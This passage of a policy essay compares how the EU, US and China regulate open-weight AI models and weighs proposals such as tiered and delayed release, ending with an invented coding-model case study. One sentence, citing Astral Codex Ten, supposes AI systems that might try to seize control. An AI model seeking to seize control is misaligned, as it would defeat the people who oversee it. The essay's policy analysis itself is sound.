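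How a company applies its framework matters as much as the wording. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against its framework and delayed the release, citing safety. Özcan and colleagues thought this might set a precedent, but noted that the review was voluntary and had no outside oversight. They also found that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its framework, which did not commit the company to publish one. The French developer Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no tests of dangerous capabilities.

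As a result, one company may withhold a model while another publishes something similar. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. General scores are a poor measure of weapons knowledge, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous, but nobody outside the two companies could tell without a common test.

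### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act has applied four basic duties to developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025:

- keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, for regulators who ask for it
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respect for owners who opt out of text mining
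- publish a summary of the training content, using the European Commission's template

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two obligations. To qualify, it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. *MusGO* (Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the exemption does not mention training data. The exemption does not require the training code either, so a model can count as open under the Act and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition.

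Many researchers consider training data as relevant to openness as weights and source code. When Batlle-Roca and colleagues surveyed 110 people connected with music research, the median answer gave all three the highest possible rating. But only one of the 16 music models they then examined had fully open training data. A law that exempted only models with open training data would therefore have exempted at most one of them.

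The Act is stricter about licences. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission excluded licences that allow only non-commercial use or that require a separate agreement above a certain scale. Kimi K3's $20 million revenue clause seems to be such a condition, as was the 700-million-user limit in Meta's Llama licences. Developers of such models would have all four duties even though anyone can download the weights.

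A developer also loses the exemption if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of a model's training calculations is six times its number of weights times its number of training tokens. If a model uses only some of its weights on each token, only those count. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is under the limit, while training one with 200 billion weights on the same data takes 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is over. The developer of a model over the limit can argue that it is less dangerous than its size suggests, and the Commission can designate models under the limit as posing systemic risk.

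Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them against attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not forbid them to publish the weights, but some of these duties are easier to meet with hosted models, because a developer can't track incidents on computers it has no access to. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice allows for this difficulty by putting more emphasis on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to the companies that will use the model.

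In 2026 the EU's institutions negotiated amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission had proposed them mainly to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, and its proposal did not change the conditions for the open-model exemption.

The exemption is probably too small to persuade anyone to publish weights, since it only reduces paperwork and a company may have to give away its main product to qualify. It mostly helps universities and small developers that would have published anyway. The duty to summarise the training data may matter more to the public, because it applies to both open and closed models.

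### The American debate over a ban

The Trump administration promised to encourage open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It argued that open models help start-ups and organisations with sensitive data, and that American open models could become global standards. It left the decision to publish with the developer, and most of the steps it proposed concerned access to computing and adoption by small businesses.

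This policy was based on the assumption that the leading open models would be American, but a year later the strongest were Chinese. By then, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. However, Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that the administration was delaying the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

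Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and released the weights on July 27, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). The American argument over banning Chinese models took place largely in those eleven days. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without prohibiting them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. By July 24, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it seemed certain some Chinese companies would go on the Entity List.

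Opponents of a ban warned about its effect on American companies. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Beijing promised to retaliate against any penalties. Brookings, a Washington research institute, compared a ban to the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blamed for higher prices, and argued that protected companies have less reason to innovate. The July industry letter, published by Microsoft (2026) and others, also opposed a ban.

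No general ban followed. In early November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Later that month, the House committees that investigated Chinese models recommended a narrower restriction that would keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

People disagree about whether a ban on Chinese AI models could work. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights. But an opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that American law can reach the services users still depend on, including sites like Hugging Face and cloud companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight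 Models*, similarly argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

Which side is right depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is so large that most people have to rent machines to run it, and a government can regulate the rental companies. GLM-5.3 fits on a single well-equipped server, so a criminal could keep using it whatever the cloud companies did. As Amodei argued, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would do more to reduce dependence on China than to prevent misuse.

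Restrictions on American developers would also face legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open weights. The First Amendment's protection of speech may be one obstacle. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends designing any licensing system as if they did.

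### A testing order that leaves out open weights

On June 2, 2026, the United States also issued an executive order on testing advanced models before release. Under the order, agencies must create a classified test of hacking ability and set a score above which a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another firm, Latham & Watkins, notes that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and made participation voluntary.

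The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the framework, that it does not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that open models might still face review later if their abilities jumped. The public can't check either report. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, outsiders still could not establish which models it covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

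If the reports are right, the government reviews closed models before release but skips open-weight ones. It can still have a closed model withdrawn later, as it showed on June 12, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the public temporarily lost access to them. Nobody can withdraw open weights after release, so only a test beforehand could prevent harm.

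Supporters of the exemption argue that open and closed models need different checks. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* says that treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. That is true of monitoring, which is possible only for hosted models, but a test of hacking ability works the same way on both. A better defence is that open models were still behind the best closed ones in August, so a threshold set at the most advanced level would have covered few of them. The exemption may also have been meant to promote American open models, as Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests.

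The difference in treatment between open and closed models may matter more than the word "voluntary" implies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration approved in July. The Center, a left-leaning research institute, wants Congress to replace this informal power with a temporary, public one that courts could review and that would also cover open weights. Under the current arrangement, a company could avoid a delay of perhaps a month by publishing its weights, which gives even the developer of a dangerous model an incentive to publish.

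American policy on open weights is unsettled. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that a national security technology strategy dated August 2026 lists 15 critical areas but does not mention open weights in its 24 pages. The White House science office still had to produce a separate AI plan.

### China's rules on services

China's main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, apply to both open and closed models. They regulate what a company offers to the public in mainland China, not which files it publishes. A company that runs a chatbot there must train it on lawfully obtained data and keep prohibited content out of its answers. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, further rules have required services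 to label AI-generated content.

A Chinese developer therefore needs approval for a public chatbot, but these measures do not require separate approval to put the same model's weights on Hugging Face. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures also place less emphasis on testing for the dangers specific to advanced AI. This may explain how Zhipu could decide for itself to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks and then publish it.

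The Chinese government may soon stop letting companies decide for themselves what to open-source. Uren reported in July that it was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

| Place | What the main rule depends on | Effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Offering a general-purpose model on the EU market | Removes two documentation duties, if the licence is free and the model poses no systemic risk |
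| United States | A closed model's score on a classified hacking test | Reportedly takes the model out of the voluntary review |
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public in China | None under the 2023 measures |

None of these rules requires a developer to compare its model with what people can already download, though that comparison matters most for judging how much harm a release would add.

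### Four proposals for deciding differently

The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels research group where Özcan and colleagues work, proposes tiers of openness. Government testing institutes would set risk thresholds and publish their methods. Most models would stay fully open, but a developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to choose a narrower form of release, such as downloads for credentialed researchers or a sandbox where people can experiment with the model without getting the weights. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already vet researchers in a similar way. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might not be safe to open at any tier.

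The tiers balance security against the technical and democratic grounds for openness by making restriction an exception that requires a stated reason. Their weakest part is the vetted download. If 200 laboratories hold a copy and each has an independent 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A leak is as irreversible as publication, so vetted downloads suit models that would be only moderately harmful if made public. A sandbox is safer for more dangerous models. The system also needs thresholds that several countries accept, since a developer elsewhere could publish an equally capable model without review.

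A simpler idea is for a company to sell access to a new model for a fixed period and then publish the weights. The company could recover some of its costs, defenders would have time to prepare, and the public would eventually get the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a related argument about AI systems that might try to seize control. If the best closed models are safe and about six months ahead, people can use them to prepare for dangerous open ones.

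Suppose a developer waits six months before publishing a model, while open models trail closed ones by four months. By the time it publishes, somebody else has probably released an equal model, so its own release adds little risk. But if every developer waits six months, there will be no equal open model, and the safety of the policy will depend entirely on what defenders did with the time. The main objection to a fixed delay is that its length isn't tied to the danger. Six months may be plenty of time to fix a browser flaw but far too little to develop a vaccine. A delay that ends when a condition is met, such as software makers patching the flaws the model found, would be better but easier to extend forever.

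Structured access lets outsiders use or examine a model without receiving a copy. It can give auditors most of what they need, but it is a poor substitute for publishing the model when people want to use it independently of its owner. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside server, and the dissident in Gladstein's example can't apply for permission under her own name. The owner can also end access at any time.

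Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, proposes requiring every company to publish the weights of any model it offers to the public, on the day it offers it. Internal and research models would be exempt. Gold (2026) makes this proposal in *An open letter to Dario*, as an alternative to Amodei's September 2026 call for governments to require outside evaluators at frontier AI companies. Gold argues that the leading companies would help write any such rules and could best afford to comply, so the rules would protect those companies.

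Gold argues that this law would slow AI development, which is economically plausible. In the invented market from the earlier commercial case, publishing the weights cost the developer more than 90% of its yearly profit. Far fewer companies would pay for expensive training on those terms. However, Gold does not specify a licence. If developers could still charge other hosts 30% of their revenue, the same company would keep more than 60% of its profit, and the law would slow development much less.

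The main objection is that the law would force companies to publish dangerous models along with harmless ones, with no way to correct a mistake. It might also concentrate power, the opposite of what Gold wants. A company could keep its best model internal, use it to do research or build products, and sell only the results, leaving the public with weaker models. Courts would also soon have to decide whether a model offered privately to 50 large customers is available to "the public", although Gold believes that companies could not game the rule.

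### One coding model, part by part

An invented example shows how the four grounds combine. A mid-sized company has trained a coding model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and it earns its money by selling access to the model. The training data mixes freely licensed code with private code from customers whose contracts forbid republishing it. The company also has a filter that blocks requests for attacks, an agent program that lets the model edit files and run commands, and a system prompt with no secrets in it. Its test set contains 100 real software flaws with working attacks, and 40 of the flaws are still unpatched.

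An independent team removed the model's safeguards and ran the test. The model built working attacks for 30 of the 100 flaws, compared with 12 for the best model that anyone can download.

| Part | Technical | Security | Commercial | Democratic | Decision for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publish, so others can rebuild the model and trace faults | Publish, except worked attacks | Keep, because rivals would use it and the contracts forbid sharing | Let programmers find out if their code is in it, but respect the customers' terms | Publish the free part and a full description; let outsiders search the rest under conditions |
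| Training code | Publish | Publish, except the exercises that teach hacking | Keep the post-training recipe | Little at stake | Publish the code for data processing and basic training |
| Weights | Publish, so others can adapt and study the model | Withhold, because the model adds a lot to existing tools | Keep, because access is the product | Divided between private use and the wishes of people at risk | Host the model; give outside testers deeper access; review every three months |
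| Safety filter | Publish, so others can improve it | Publish the filter, but keep the current policy and settings | Publish, because it helps sell the model | Publish, so users can challenge wrong refusals | Publish a version |
| Hazardous test set | Publish, so others can repeat the test | Withhold, especially the unpatched flaws | Little at stake | Let an independent body inspect it | Publish the method and scores; release each flaw some time after its patch |
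| System prompt | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Agent software | Publish | Publish, so users can check what it may touch | Publish, because it brings customers to the model | Publish, so customers can switch models | Publish |

All four grounds support publishing the system prompt and the agent software. They also nearly agree on publishing the filter, once the company separates it from the settings it can change quickly. A company that withheld these parts as well as the weights could not cite security as the reason.

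The reasons for and against release conflict over the weights, the training data and the hazardous tests. Compromise is easier for the data, which outsiders can search without owning, and for the tests, which the company can release one flaw at a time. The weights can't be divided in the same way, because people either can or can't run the model without permission.

The decision about the weights depends on the gap between 30 and 12. If a rival published a model that scored 28, the company's own release would add little, and the difference of two could easily be chance. The commercial reason for keeping the weights private would also weaken, because customers could get nearly the same ability elsewhere for much less money. If the company then published its weights soon after the rival did, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had withheld them because it was worried about attackers or about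 sales. The company could make its reasons easier to check by announcing beforehand how high an open model would have to score for it to publish.

Evidence about safeguards could also change the answer, but filtering the training data is much less promising for hacking than for biology. Faster patching would help more, because a model that scores 30 on old flaws would enable fewer successful attacks if most users received patches within days.

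Other facts could affect the decisions about the remaining parts. If researchers who could only search the training data found nearly as many faults as those with a full copy, there would be little reason to contest the customers' contracts. If the company started selling the agent program instead of access to the model, it would have a commercial reason to keep the program and might gladly release the weights. The democratic column would be better supported if somebody had asked a representative group of citizens what they wanted, including people who would never use the model but could be harmed by an attack.

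Current law would give the company little help with any of this. In the EU, the model's training run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, so the model would not qualify for the open-source exemption even under the freest licence. The company would have to test the model and reduce its risks, but it would still decide whether to publish. In the United States, the company could offer the closed model for government review, but if the reports about the framework are right, it could publish the weights without any review.
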